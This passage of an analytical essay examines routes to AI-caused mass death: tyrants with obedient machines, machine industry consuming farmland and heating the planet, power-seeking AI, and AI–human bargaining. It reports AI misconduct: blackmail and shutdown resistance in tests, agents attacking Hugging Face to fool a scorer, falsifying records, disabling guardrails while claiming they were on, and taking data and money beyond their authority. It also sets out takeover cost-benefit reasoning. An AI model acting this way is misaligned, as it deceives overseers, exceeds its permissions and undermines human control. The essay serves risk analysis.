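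Even if AI made goods abundant, those who controlled it could still kill out of fear. The danger would probably be greatest during the transition, when a new regime had enough machines to kill on a large scale but did not yet feel secure. Once it had complete control, it would have little to fear from unarmed people. States could also still go to war. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes states that no longer need each other's trade and have programmed their drone fleets to retaliate when a border is crossed. Small clashes grow into a war that kills almost everyone. In another of the paper's scenarios, a robotics company at war with governments releases a disease and tries to use its private vaccine to bargain for safety. These are illustrations, not forecasts, but the killers in them act out of fear, as killers often have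 in the past.

Ideology would be the hardest motive to remove through wealth. A ruler who believed that most people were inferior, or that they were ruining the planet, would still believe it even if food were cheap.

### Neglect by a rich government

Rich governments have let people die through neglect, which requires no motive to kill. A plant disease began destroying Ireland's potato crops in 1845, when Ireland was part of the United Kingdom, the world's leading industrial power. About a million people died. In the summer of 1847, government soup kitchens were feeding around 3 million people a day, so the state was clearly able to get food to the hungry. But it closed the kitchens that autumn and shifted the cost of relief to Irish taxpayers. In total it spent about £10 million on the famine, half of what it had paid to compensate slave owners in the 1830s.

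During the Irish famine of the 1840s, British officials feared that generous aid would make the Irish dependent, and many saw Irish poverty as a moral failing. Some landlords evicted tenants because their land earned more as pasture. The government let people die whom it could have saved, though it did not set out to exterminate them. Relief would take a much smaller share of an automated economy's output, but the famine shows that contempt and bad economic theory can stop a rich government from paying for relief it can afford.

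### What would restrain a ruler who no longer needed people

Most wealthy and powerful people show no sign of wanting to kill everyone else. Many have friends and relatives outside the elite, and people who enjoy status usually want others to admire them. Qatar's monarchs support citizens whose work they hardly need. But the people who control AI after a coup would probably be those who were willing to stage one, so the average billionaire or general is a poor guide to how they would behave.

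Other governments would also remain unless one group took over the whole world. Vietnam's invasion ended Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia in January 1979, but by then the regime had caused the deaths of perhaps a fifth of the population or more. In Rwanda in 1994, outside governments withdrew most of the UN's peacekeepers while militias, soldiers and ordinary civilians killed at least half a million people. Foreign states therefore limit how far a massacre can spread more dependably than they protect its first victims. To kill people in other countries, a ruler would have to defeat their armies, some of which have nuclear weapons. Even if the ruler succeeded, the ruling group would still be alive, so humans would not go extinct.

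These restraints would have to last as long as people remained defenceless. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that power passed to someone willing to exterminate the population, the chance of it happening would be about 10 percent within a century and about 39 percent within 500 years. Nobody knows the true yearly chance. Past tyrants died or lost the support of their armies, but machines could serve a tyrant's chosen successors indefinitely.

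## How machine industry could take the land, energy and climate people need

People could also die without any ruler or AI system wanting them dead. Machine-run industry might grow until it took the land, water and power that people need for food, or heated the planet so much that most of it was too hot to live in. People have wiped out many species in a similar way, by clearing forests to make room for farms.

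### Competition for farmland

If a landowner can earn more from solar panels than from wheat, either wheat becomes more expensive or the landowner stops growing it. Suppose a hectare yields 4 tonnes of wheat a year, enough calories for about 16 people, and a power company offers $20,000 a year to rent it. To match that offer, a farmer would have to charge each of those 16 people $1,250 more a year, or $3.42 a day. A decent basic income would cover this, but it is more than the entire income of someone living on $3 a day.

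The outcome depends on whether people's incomes keep up with rents. If rents doubled every year, rent alone would reach about $110 a day per person after five years, and a fixed basic income would be nearly worthless. People who owned land, or shares in the companies renting it, would grow richer as land became scarcer. Barnett describes an extreme case in which AI systems become so numerous that their demand for land makes food unaffordable for anyone living on wages, though he accepts that this may seem very speculative.

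Fuel production already competes with food production for crops. American fuel companies turn more than a third of the country's maize into ethanol, partly because the law requires fuel suppliers to blend it into petrol. When world food prices soared in 2007 and 2008, some economists blamed biofuels for most of the rise and others for only a small part. Drivers in rich countries could outbid poor people for maize without wanting anyone to go hungry.

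Machine industry would also compete for water and power. Farming uses about 70 percent of the fresh water people take from rivers, lakes and wells, and making nitrogen fertiliser takes a lot of energy.

AI still uses only a small share of the world's land and electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in 2025 that data centres had used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity the year before, about 1.5 percent of the world total, and expected them to use around 945 by 2030. A solar farm produces roughly 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Farms cover about 48 million square kilometres, or 45 percent of the world's habitable land. Powering every data centre in 2030 with solar panels on former farmland would take only about 0.02 percent of that area.

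Industry would have to grow enormously before it threatened the world's food supply. Deserts and other barren land cover at least 20 million square kilometres, and solar farms there could supply ten times as much energy as the world now uses. But developers often prefer flat land near cities and power lines, so some regions could lose their farms much earlier.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. As the physics blog Do the Math explains, the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to be warmer to radiate more. The world uses about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so the warming from this heat is negligible today. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse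 gases people have added to the air.

The energy that a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so the warming from waste heat is roughly:

warming = T × ((1 + h)^(1/4) − 1)

Here h is waste heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight, and T is the temperature at which the Earth radiates to space, about 255 kelvin (−18°C). The Earth would warm by about 0.6 degrees if waste heat reached 1 percent of absorbed sunlight, and by about 6 degrees if it reached 10 percent. Balbi and Lingam use the average surface temperature of 288 kelvin for T, which gives 0.7 and 6.9 degrees. The oceans would delay the warming by at least a few years. Feedbacks would probably at least double it, mainly because warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas.

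Energy use would have to grow 60-fold to reach 1 percent of absorbed sunlight and 600-fold to reach 10 percent. The time this takes depends on the growth rate:

| Yearly growth in energy use | Years to 1% (0.6 degrees) | Years to 10% (6 degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, the average since about 1800 | 207 | 323 |
| 18%, the growth of output in Korinek and Suh's scenarios with full automation | 25 | 39 |
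| 30% | 16 | 24 |
| 41%, or doubling every two years | 12 | 18 |
| 100%, or doubling every year | 6 | 9 |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6 degrees might make ecosystems collapse worldwide, and that 12 degrees could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for people. At 30 percent growth, direct warming would go from 6 to 12 degrees in about three years, so a government that waited for clear signs of harm would have very little time to act.

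Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, calculates that economic growth of 35 percent a year would boil the oceans in about 26 years. He assumes that energy use would grow by 31.5 percent a year but uses 35 percent in the last step. His own assumptions give 30 years, and people would die of heat long before the oceans boiled.

### Which energy sources the calculation covers

The calculation applies to fossil fuels and to nuclear fission and fusion, because they release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. It also applies to solar power that satellites collect in space and beam to Earth. Wind and hydroelectric power add little or no heat directly.

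Solar panels on the ground add less heat than nuclear power, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels would add about 30 percent as much heat as a nuclear source of the same power. Real panels turn only about a fifth of the light into electricity, so on otherwise similar assumptions they would add about 1.5 units of heat per unit of electricity, compared with about 3 for a typical nuclear plant.

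Ground-based solar power would run out of land before it caused much warming. Producing 1,200 terawatts, the 1 percent level, would take about 120 million square kilometres, more than all the habitable land on Earth. After about 13 years of 30 percent growth, solar farms would cover an area equal to all the world's barren land and farmland.

Fossil fuels would cause dangerous greenhouse warming well before their waste heat mattered. Burning them at 12,000 terawatts would also use up the world's proved reserves in less than two months. Waste heat is therefore a danger mainly in an economy that runs on fusion, advanced fission or power from space.

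### How fast machine industry could grow

The fastest sustained large-scale growth so far has been much slower than 30 percent a year. China's electricity generation grew by about 12 percent a year in the 2000s, during one of the biggest industrial booms in history. The scenario in which the Earth warms by 6 degrees within 24 years would require the whole world to grow more than twice as fast as China's electricity generation did, for more than twice as long.

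Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that even faster growth is possible. He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, along with the buildings and equipment they owned. He adds the robots and computer chips needed to replace the workers, then calculates how fast all the industries could expand together if they reinvested everything they produced. In this calculation, output doubles about once a year. Allowing for construction delays, doubling still takes less than two years, though closer to two than one without fossil fuels. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce rather than reinvesting it, because extra factories would be useless without workers to run them.

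Growth would start more slowly, because hardly any of the necessary robots exist yet. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after AGI arrives, and two more to double again. His estimate is cautious in that he assumes no new technology. But the tables show what industries needed when people did the work, so he also has to assume that robots could do all of it cheaply, which is optimistic.

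Even a few tasks that machines could not do might keep industry below the danger level. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and he expects machines to have learned the remaining tasks by then. But a 20-fold rise would take energy use to only about 400 terawatts, a third of the 1 percent level. If he were wrong and machines never learned those tasks, waste heat would never become a serious problem.

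Other economists expect far less growth. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 1 percent to American output over ten years. Binder objects that this kind of estimate essentially assumes AI will not improve beyond its 2023 abilities. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine arguments against expecting very fast growth and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that such growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks in production.

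### Companies that need no people

Fast growth would kill people only if nobody set aside enough land and energy for them. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how this failure could happen in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his scenario, as in *Gradual Disempowerment*, competition pushes companies to let software manage their staff and negotiate their deals. Automated mining, construction, manufacturing and power companies increasingly trade with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

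For a long time people have little to complain about, because the companies give the workers they replace generous retirement packages and sell goods very cheaply. This makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing, and countries with strict rules fall behind those with loose ones. By the time people understand the danger, they depend on the companies for basic needs and could not shut them down without a civil war. The companies then gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

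Critch tells three versions of the story, which differ in whether software replaces managers or engineers first and whether banks keep up. All three end the same way because competition drives them. He concludes that making one company's AI safe would not be enough, since its competitors would carry on, and that societies also need ways to reduce the pressure to compete.

As with gradual disempowerment, the obvious objection is that the companies' human owners could tell them to grow food. This scenario can therefore happen only if the owners lose control at some point, perhaps because boards stop checking their AIs' decisions so their companies can keep up with competitors.

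An economy that looked after people would grow more slowly than one that didn't, but how much more slowly depends on how much it spent on them. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. After ten years it would be 64 times its original size, while a rival that reinvested everything and doubled every year would be about 1,000 times larger than when it started. But an economy that spent 1 percent of its output on people would end up only about 7 percent smaller than that rival. Once output had grown tenfold, that 1 percent would more than pay for everyone's food at today's prices. Competition could therefore lower living standards a lot without giving companies much reason to let people starve.

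### The labour-force scenario

Critch and Tsimerman include a similar story in their taxonomy of ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans. They classify each scenario by who intended to kill: nobody, a state, another institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or an AI system. A scenario that fits more than one category goes into the first one listed. They also count a scenario as intentional if someone means to kill only some people but almost everyone dies.

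In the scenario where nobody intends to kill, many people come to see their robots as friends, and some countries grant robots legal rights. In 2030 robots begin to join the workforce as legal persons, and they soon become the world's main producers and consumers. Humans become a minority of voters. In a growing number of places, solar panels earn more than crops, and pollution that doesn't affect machines makes some regions poisonous to people. Machines kill people who resist violently, and most of the rest starve within a few years after the world gives up farming.

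This timetable looks much too fast. Solar panels on all the world's farmland would supply about 24 times the energy the world uses today. On Binder's growth path, the economy would take roughly a decade after AGI arrives to use that much energy. The scenario also depends on people choosing to let robots own property and vote.

### Rules and technologies that could protect people

People could live on much less land than farms use now. Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek estimated in 2018 that a world without meat and dairy would need only about a quarter of today's farmland. Factories can also grow edible protein from microbes, using electricity and very little land. Humanity's food supplies only about 0.9 terawatts of energy, so even a very inefficient process could feed everyone with a small part of an automated economy's power. Feeding people this way would require no new laws as long as they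 could afford the food or owned the factories, but it would not keep the planet cool.

Property rights let farmers refuse to sell their land, but many would sell, and people who own no land would still face higher food prices. Zoning is more reliable because it can forbid industrial use of farmland. Governments could reserve the 16 million square kilometres now used for crops, about a ninth of the world's land, and leave machine industry most of the rest. Both protections depend on courts and police enforcing them against powerful companies.

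Environmental law is harder to make effective, because heat released in one country warms all the others. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out nearly all production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, but these had affordable substitutes. Carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half since governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992. Companies run by machines might also have little reason of their own to stop releasing heat in time, since machines can work at temperatures that would kill people.

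Binder doubts that governments could stop the expansion altogether, because any country that allowed it would soon be far richer and better armed. In an interview with Forethought, he argues that output could double about once a year even under heavy regulation. His argument about competition between countries is weaker against a rule that only protected cropland or limited waste heat, because a country would gain less by breaking it. Someone would still have to enforce the rule against countries or companies that had grown very powerful.

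Industry could also move into space, where its heat would not warm the Earth. The sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so if industry kept growing, there would eventually be good reason to move it. But it would start on Earth, where the mines and factories are. If energy use doubled every year or two, industry could overheat the planet before most of it had moved, unless people could still enforce a limit or the AI systems in charge were willing to slow growth for our sake.

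## Whether AI systems would seek power over people

A ruler can misuse obedient machines, and competing companies can use up farmland without anyone wanting people to starve. Misaligned AI adds another danger, which is that the systems might try to take control from people in pursuit of their own goals. The usual argument that they would do so has four steps:

1. Training produces systems that pursue goals. Developers first train a model to predict text that people have written. They then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score on a task. On long tasks, systems that keep working towards a result score well.
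2. These goals may differ from the ones the developers intended. A scoring program can reward only what it detects, so if a model cheats and the program misses it, training strengthens the cheating.
3. Very different goals give a system the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being stopped. Philosophers call this thesis instrumental convergence.
4. People hold most of the resources and can switch the system off, so a capable enough system may act against them.

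The conclusion is much less likely than any single step. Someone who thought each step 90 percent likely, given the ones before it, would put the conclusion at 66 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be 6 percent.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularized instrumental convergence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, illustrates it with an AI whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of π as possible. More computers would let it calculate more digits, so it has a reason to acquire computers and the energy to run them. If people switched it off, it would stop calculating, so it has a reason to stop them. If they gave it a new goal, it would no longer try to calculate π, so it has a reason to prevent that too. People can interfere with the AI, and they use land and energy that could go to computers, so they are an obstacle to its goal even though it isn't hostile to them.

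### How many goals lead to power-seeking

The π machine's goal has no end, since there is always another digit, but many other goals can be completed. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would delay the milk. He also points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail.

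Gallow tests the thesis mathematically by supposing that we know nothing about what an AI wants. He gives every possible course of events a random value, with none favoured in advance, and assumes that the AI picks the action with the highest expected value. If it has only two options, such as seizing a resource or leaving it alone, it is equally likely to prefer either. With more options or a series of choices, he finds three biases:

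- **Certainty.** The AI is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. An action with many possible results has an expected value close to the average, so it is less often the best option.
- **Keeping options open.** Suppose the AI can take today's prize or wait for one of nine later prizes. Today's prize has only a 10 percent chance of being the one it wants most, so there is a 90 percent chance that it waits.
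- **Keeping its desires.** Suppose the AI can choose between A and B later if it keeps its present desires, but will certainly choose A if it changes them. Two of the three possible outcomes require it to keep its desires. If their values are drawn in the same way, the chance that it keeps them is two in three.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or gaining resources. Keeping options open can even be dangerous for the AI. Suppose it can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and that it faces the same choice again each time it plays and survives. An AI with random desires will probably play at least once, because playing leads to more choices. He concludes that instrumental convergence is "mostly false", though it contains "grains of truth".

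This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because an AI can be dangerous without being biased towards harm. Gallow also proves that if there are four options, each has at least a 12.5 percent chance of being chosen. If one of those options were seizing everything people own, that risk would be alarming. Real decisions involve many more options, which makes the guaranteed minimum tiny, but the proof doesn't show that the actual chance is also tiny.

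The result also depends on assuming that the AI can care about its own actions as much as their outcomes. Under this assumption, an AI that wants digits of π might dislike interrupting its calculations to seize computers. Gallow notes that many earlier mathematical studies assumed instead that an AI cares only about outcomes that several different actions could bring about, which makes resources more valuable to it. Neither assumption describes training very well. Developers don't pick desires at random, and money and computing power are useful for many of the tasks they train agents to do. Gallow thinks judging the danger requires studying which desires AI systems actually have.

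Other philosophers question particular parts of the thesis. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that a rational agent need not protect its goals, because an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. If they are right, the π machine could rationally let people reprogram it. But it might still resist, because until it is reprogrammed its goal is still to get more digits, and it can foresee that the change would leave it with fewer. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and doubts that existing accounts support the frightening conclusion.

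### Wanting more without wanting everything

An AI could want more resources without wanting to take over the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which seek power but do not destroy every rival, partly because they may care at least modestly about people in other countries. Grace argues that taking over the world may also be too difficult to be worthwhile. She notes that ruling the world might slightly improve someone's chances of finding a partner, but nobody tries it for that reason because it is extremely difficult.

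A simple calculation shows when a takeover would be worth attempting. Suppose an AI gets L by working within the rules, T if a takeover succeeds, and nothing if it fails. If p is the chance of success, the attempt is worthwhile only if:

p > L / T

An AI system that can get 99 percent of what it wants by obeying the rules has reason to risk that on a takeover only if its chance of success is above 99 percent. A machine built to calculate digits of π might have only a millionth of the computers it could get by taking over. If it valued each computer equally, it would gamble on odds slightly better than one in a million. The danger from a misaligned AI therefore depends heavily on whether it would be satisfied with less than total control. It also depends on the AI's chance of success, which rises as AI systems become more capable. An AI might also gain power peacefully, without taking this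 gamble.

Grace adds that taking over the world makes sense only for a system with long-term goals. Someone trying to win a timed chess game, for example, doesn't stop to raise money for a better chess computer. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to train AI systems that do, although such goals could arise by accident.

Grace also tests the argument by applying it to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from humanity's and seek money and influence, but few people expect them to wipe us out. One explanation is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse to take part in something terrible. Grace replies that this difference should then be an explicit part of the argument about AI. A fully automated company would lack this check because it would have no employees to refuse.

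Grace concluded in 2022 that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. One of the gaps she found in the argument for that risk has since narrowed. She thought customers might mostly want systems that turn one thing into another, such as a description into a picture, without trying to achieve anything in the world. By 2026 the leading companies were selling agents that worked for hours towards a result.

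### Experiments with conflicting goals

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether AI models would harm people to protect themselves or their goals. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies the job of handling email at an invented firm. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. In a more contrived scenario, most of the models would cancel a call for help and let an executive die.

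The models did not blackmail anyone when they faced neither replacement nor a conflict with the company's goals. This fits instrumental convergence, because they used blackmail only when it served a purpose. But the researchers had deliberately left them few other ways to succeed, and a model trained on fiction may recognise such a set-up and continue the story. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This makes it harder to argue that the models were only continuing a story, though what a model writes does not always reflect what drives its behaviour.

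Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would let people switch them off. It gave them maths problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 model prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then told models that the shutdown took priority over the maths, and the resistance disappeared. They concluded that the original instructions had been ambiguous. Palisade later found that several newer models sometimes interfered even when their instructions clearly forbade it.

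A model that blocks a shutdown to finish some maths problems is behaving as instrumental convergence predicts, and it can do so without fearing death. But if one clear sentence telling it to allow the shutdown stops this behaviour, the model prioritises following instructions over staying switched on.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known case outside an invented scenario began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack software. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95 percent of the agents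 involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use.

The agents were trying to pass the test. Between 30 and 40 percent of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, and agents that got one of these often looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce correct answers to any task, but they believed the automatic scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

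Several details support the argument that AI systems would seek power. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90 percent of the 533 already active in the group when the attack began quickly joined. They pursued access, information and allies because these were useful, as instrumental convergence predicts. Some risked failing their own task to help the group. Many also tried to falsify records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the records investigators examined contained false entries, all apparently small tests.

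Other details suggest a narrower goal. In a shorter account of the investigation, also called *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents rarely seemed to intend to deceive people, and that they falsified records to fool the scorer. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started took part. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to work together in some situations, and the agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

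The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Since that model had taken part in the attack, Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Other incidents in 2026

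The UK's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in its own tests. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that agents running on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online. These included trying to trick a person into running malicious code, according to *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026).

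Companies disclosed many more cases during the autumn. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them. Google, Meta and Anthropic also acknowledged that their models had got into real computer systems without permission. Testers at those three companies had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents had bypassed restrictions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from a test environment or faked results.

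By October, OpenAI's public list contained 19 incidents. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes four from June, three of which the company discovered only in August or September. In one, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet and used it to buy something it needed for its task. It considered whether it had permission, but reasoned that the money was probably abandoned and that somebody else might steal it. In another, an agent that OpenAI had asked to find public information downloaded 147,451 rows of private data and didn't tell the people assessing it.

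Two further disclosures show how hard it is to infer goals from behaviour. In October, *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* (Collins, 2026) reported that agents had disabled their safeguards and then told researchers the safeguards were still on. OpenAI was unsure whether the agents were evading control or were just too persistent. In November, the company disclosed that an agent had written programs that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the agent never ran them, and that OpenAI suspected the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions.

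Agents also exceed their authority in ordinary work. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities found agents doing this in 19.2 percent of thousands of test runs. It also describes an agent that began deleting the email of Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, although she had told it to wait for her approval. The agent had apparently lost her instruction while condensing a very full inbox to fit its limited memory. Losing an instruction this way can cause damage, but it is not evidence that the agent seeks power.

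### Success in correcting bad behaviour

Developers have greatly reduced some kinds of misbehaviour once they knew about them. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained the models o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against deceiving people before acting. The share of test runs in which the models secretly broke the rules fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released a few months after the blackmail study, almost never blackmailed anyone in similar tests.

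Such improvements are hard to interpret because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. OpenAI and Apollo's training also made models more likely to mention that they might be in a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to use to detect tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model does not detect a test. The incidents of 2026 also show that removing known kinds of misbehaviour does not prevent new ones.

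In February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on its own as very low but not negligible. It had reached much the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4 the year before, and METR broadly agreed after reviewing that earlier assessment. These ratings concern particular models that were not capable of taking over the world, whatever their goals, so they provide little evidence about more capable systems. Anthropic also published them before companies disclosed the incidents of the summer and autumn.

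### Values learned from human text

Models may learn fairly human values because they start by imitating people. Some writers fear that if an AI missed just one human value, such as our dislike of boredom, the future it built would be worthless to us. Grace compares learning values to learning to draw faces. A child drawing from memory may leave out the nose, but image models trained on photographs almost never do. If AI systems learned values as well as they have learned faces, the remaining errors might be no larger than the differences between people's values.

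Cohen and Hutter go further in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, arguing that an AI trained purely to imitate people would very probably not cause extinction. They reason that nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it, so an AI that took control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a human. A reader replied that people have lacked the ability to take total control but may still have wanted it. He guessed that more than a tenth of people would take $10 trillion without anyone's consent if they could get away with it. This is a good objection to the claim that imitators would not seize power, but it does little to show that they would kill everyone afterwards.

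The argument covers only part of how developers train today's agents. Developers first train an agent to imitate people, but then use reinforcement learning to reward it for succeeding, whether or not a person would have behaved that way. Cohen and Hutter do not offer the same reassurance about systems trained this way to plan over long periods, and they think a capable enough one could well make human extinction likely.

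Human writing also contains villains, and training can lead a model to act like one. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile answers to about 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the examples made clear that the user wanted flawed code for a computer security class. The model had apparently learned to act like the kind of character who would secretly give people bad code.

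### From breaking rules to seeking power

In most of the incidents of 2026, agents broke rules, sometimes knowingly, because it helped them finish a task, much as an employee might forge a signature to meet a deadline. Such an employee is dishonest but probably doesn't want to take over the company. The incidents are good evidence that training can produce systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and that such systems sometimes seek access and help they are not supposed to have, but they are not evidence that any system wanted to rule people or kill them.

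A few details are harder to explain by the task alone. One of the agents in Financiarul's account knew it was not allowed to use the internet but found a way to. It kept improving this method after finding another way to answer, and even after finishing the task. The Hugging Face attackers who sacrificed their own chances were also pursuing something beyond their own score. Perhaps these were only habits rewarded in training, but a habit of gathering access that persists beyond any particular task would be close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

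It is unclear whether more training would turn cheating into something worse. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks OpenAI's scoring programs may have rewarded cheating they did not detect, making it more likely to happen again. In an experiment published in 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, and in 12 percent of runs it tried to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated but mostly did not misbehave in other ways.

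Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, considers it a major warning. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that by early 2027 agents will probably be able to keep unauthorised copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models and gradually gain control of the company's work. But she says the agents in the July attack were not trying very hard to hide or to plan far ahead. One reader suggested the simpler explanation that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task.

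Both could be right about July, but they disagree about what comes next. That depends on whether future systems have goals that last longer than a single task, and whether anything less than control could satisfy those goals. A system could be dangerous without hating people. The π machine would give up a computer only if keeping it meant computing fewer digits overall, so it would behave well only as long as people could still make sure that taking a computer reduced its total.

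## Whether AI systems and people would fight or settle

Even an AI willing to take people's computers without giving anything in return might prefer a deal if taking them meant a war. States face a similar choice. War destroys things that both sides want, so both could usually gain by agreeing in advance on roughly the division that fighting would have produced. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon used a simple bargaining model to explain why states sometimes fight anyway. The argument that AI systems and people would settle relies on the same model.

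### The range of possible deals

Suppose an AI and humanity both want a stock of resources worth 1. If they fight, the AI wins everything with probability p, and people win everything otherwise. The war costs the AI c_A and costs people c_H, measured in the same units. On average the AI gets p − c_A from fighting, so it prefers any deal that gives it more than that. People get 1 − p − c_H, so they prefer any deal that leaves them more than that. Both sides therefore prefer a deal to a war if the AI's share, x, lies in this bargaining range:

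p − c_A < x < p + c_H

The range is c_A + c_H wide, so some deal is better for both sides as long as war costs anything at all. If p is 0.8, c_A is 0.1 and c_H is 0.15, the AI will insist on at least 70 percent and people will concede up to 95 percent. People then end up with somewhere between 5 and 30 percent, depending on how well each side bargains. The range moves as the AI gets stronger:

| AI's chance of winning | Cost to the AI | Cost to people | Share left for people |
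|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.15 | 35% to 60% |
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.15 | 5% to 30% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0% to 11% |
| 99% | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0% to 1.1% |

A peaceful settlement is possible in every row of the table, but in the last row people keep at most 1.1 percent. When an AI is almost certain to win, the most that people can keep is roughly what the AI would lose in a war. People are then protected by the damage they could still do while losing. The lower limit of zero doesn't hold if a deal would leave people to starve, because they would have nothing to lose by fighting.

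Fearon gave three reasons why rational states might go to war. They may disagree about who would win, because each has private information and a motive to bluff. One side may be unable to promise credibly to keep a deal. Or they may be fighting over something they cannot divide. The last reason is probably the least important here, since land, energy and computers are easy to divide.

### What an AI would weigh

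The model reduces an AI's reasons to two numbers, p and c_A. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists them in more detail. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, considers an AI that can plan and has long-term goals, and asks when an attempt to take over would be rational for it. The answer depends on five things:

- **The peaceful alternative (S).** How much the AI values the best it can do without a takeover.
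- **The chance of success (p).** How likely it thinks a takeover attempt is to work.
- **The value of winning (W).** How much it wants the world it would actually win, which might be in ruins or shared with other AIs.
- **Dislike of the means (M).** How much it objects to what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing.
- **The value of failing (F).** How it would fare if the attempt failed, for example if people shut it down.

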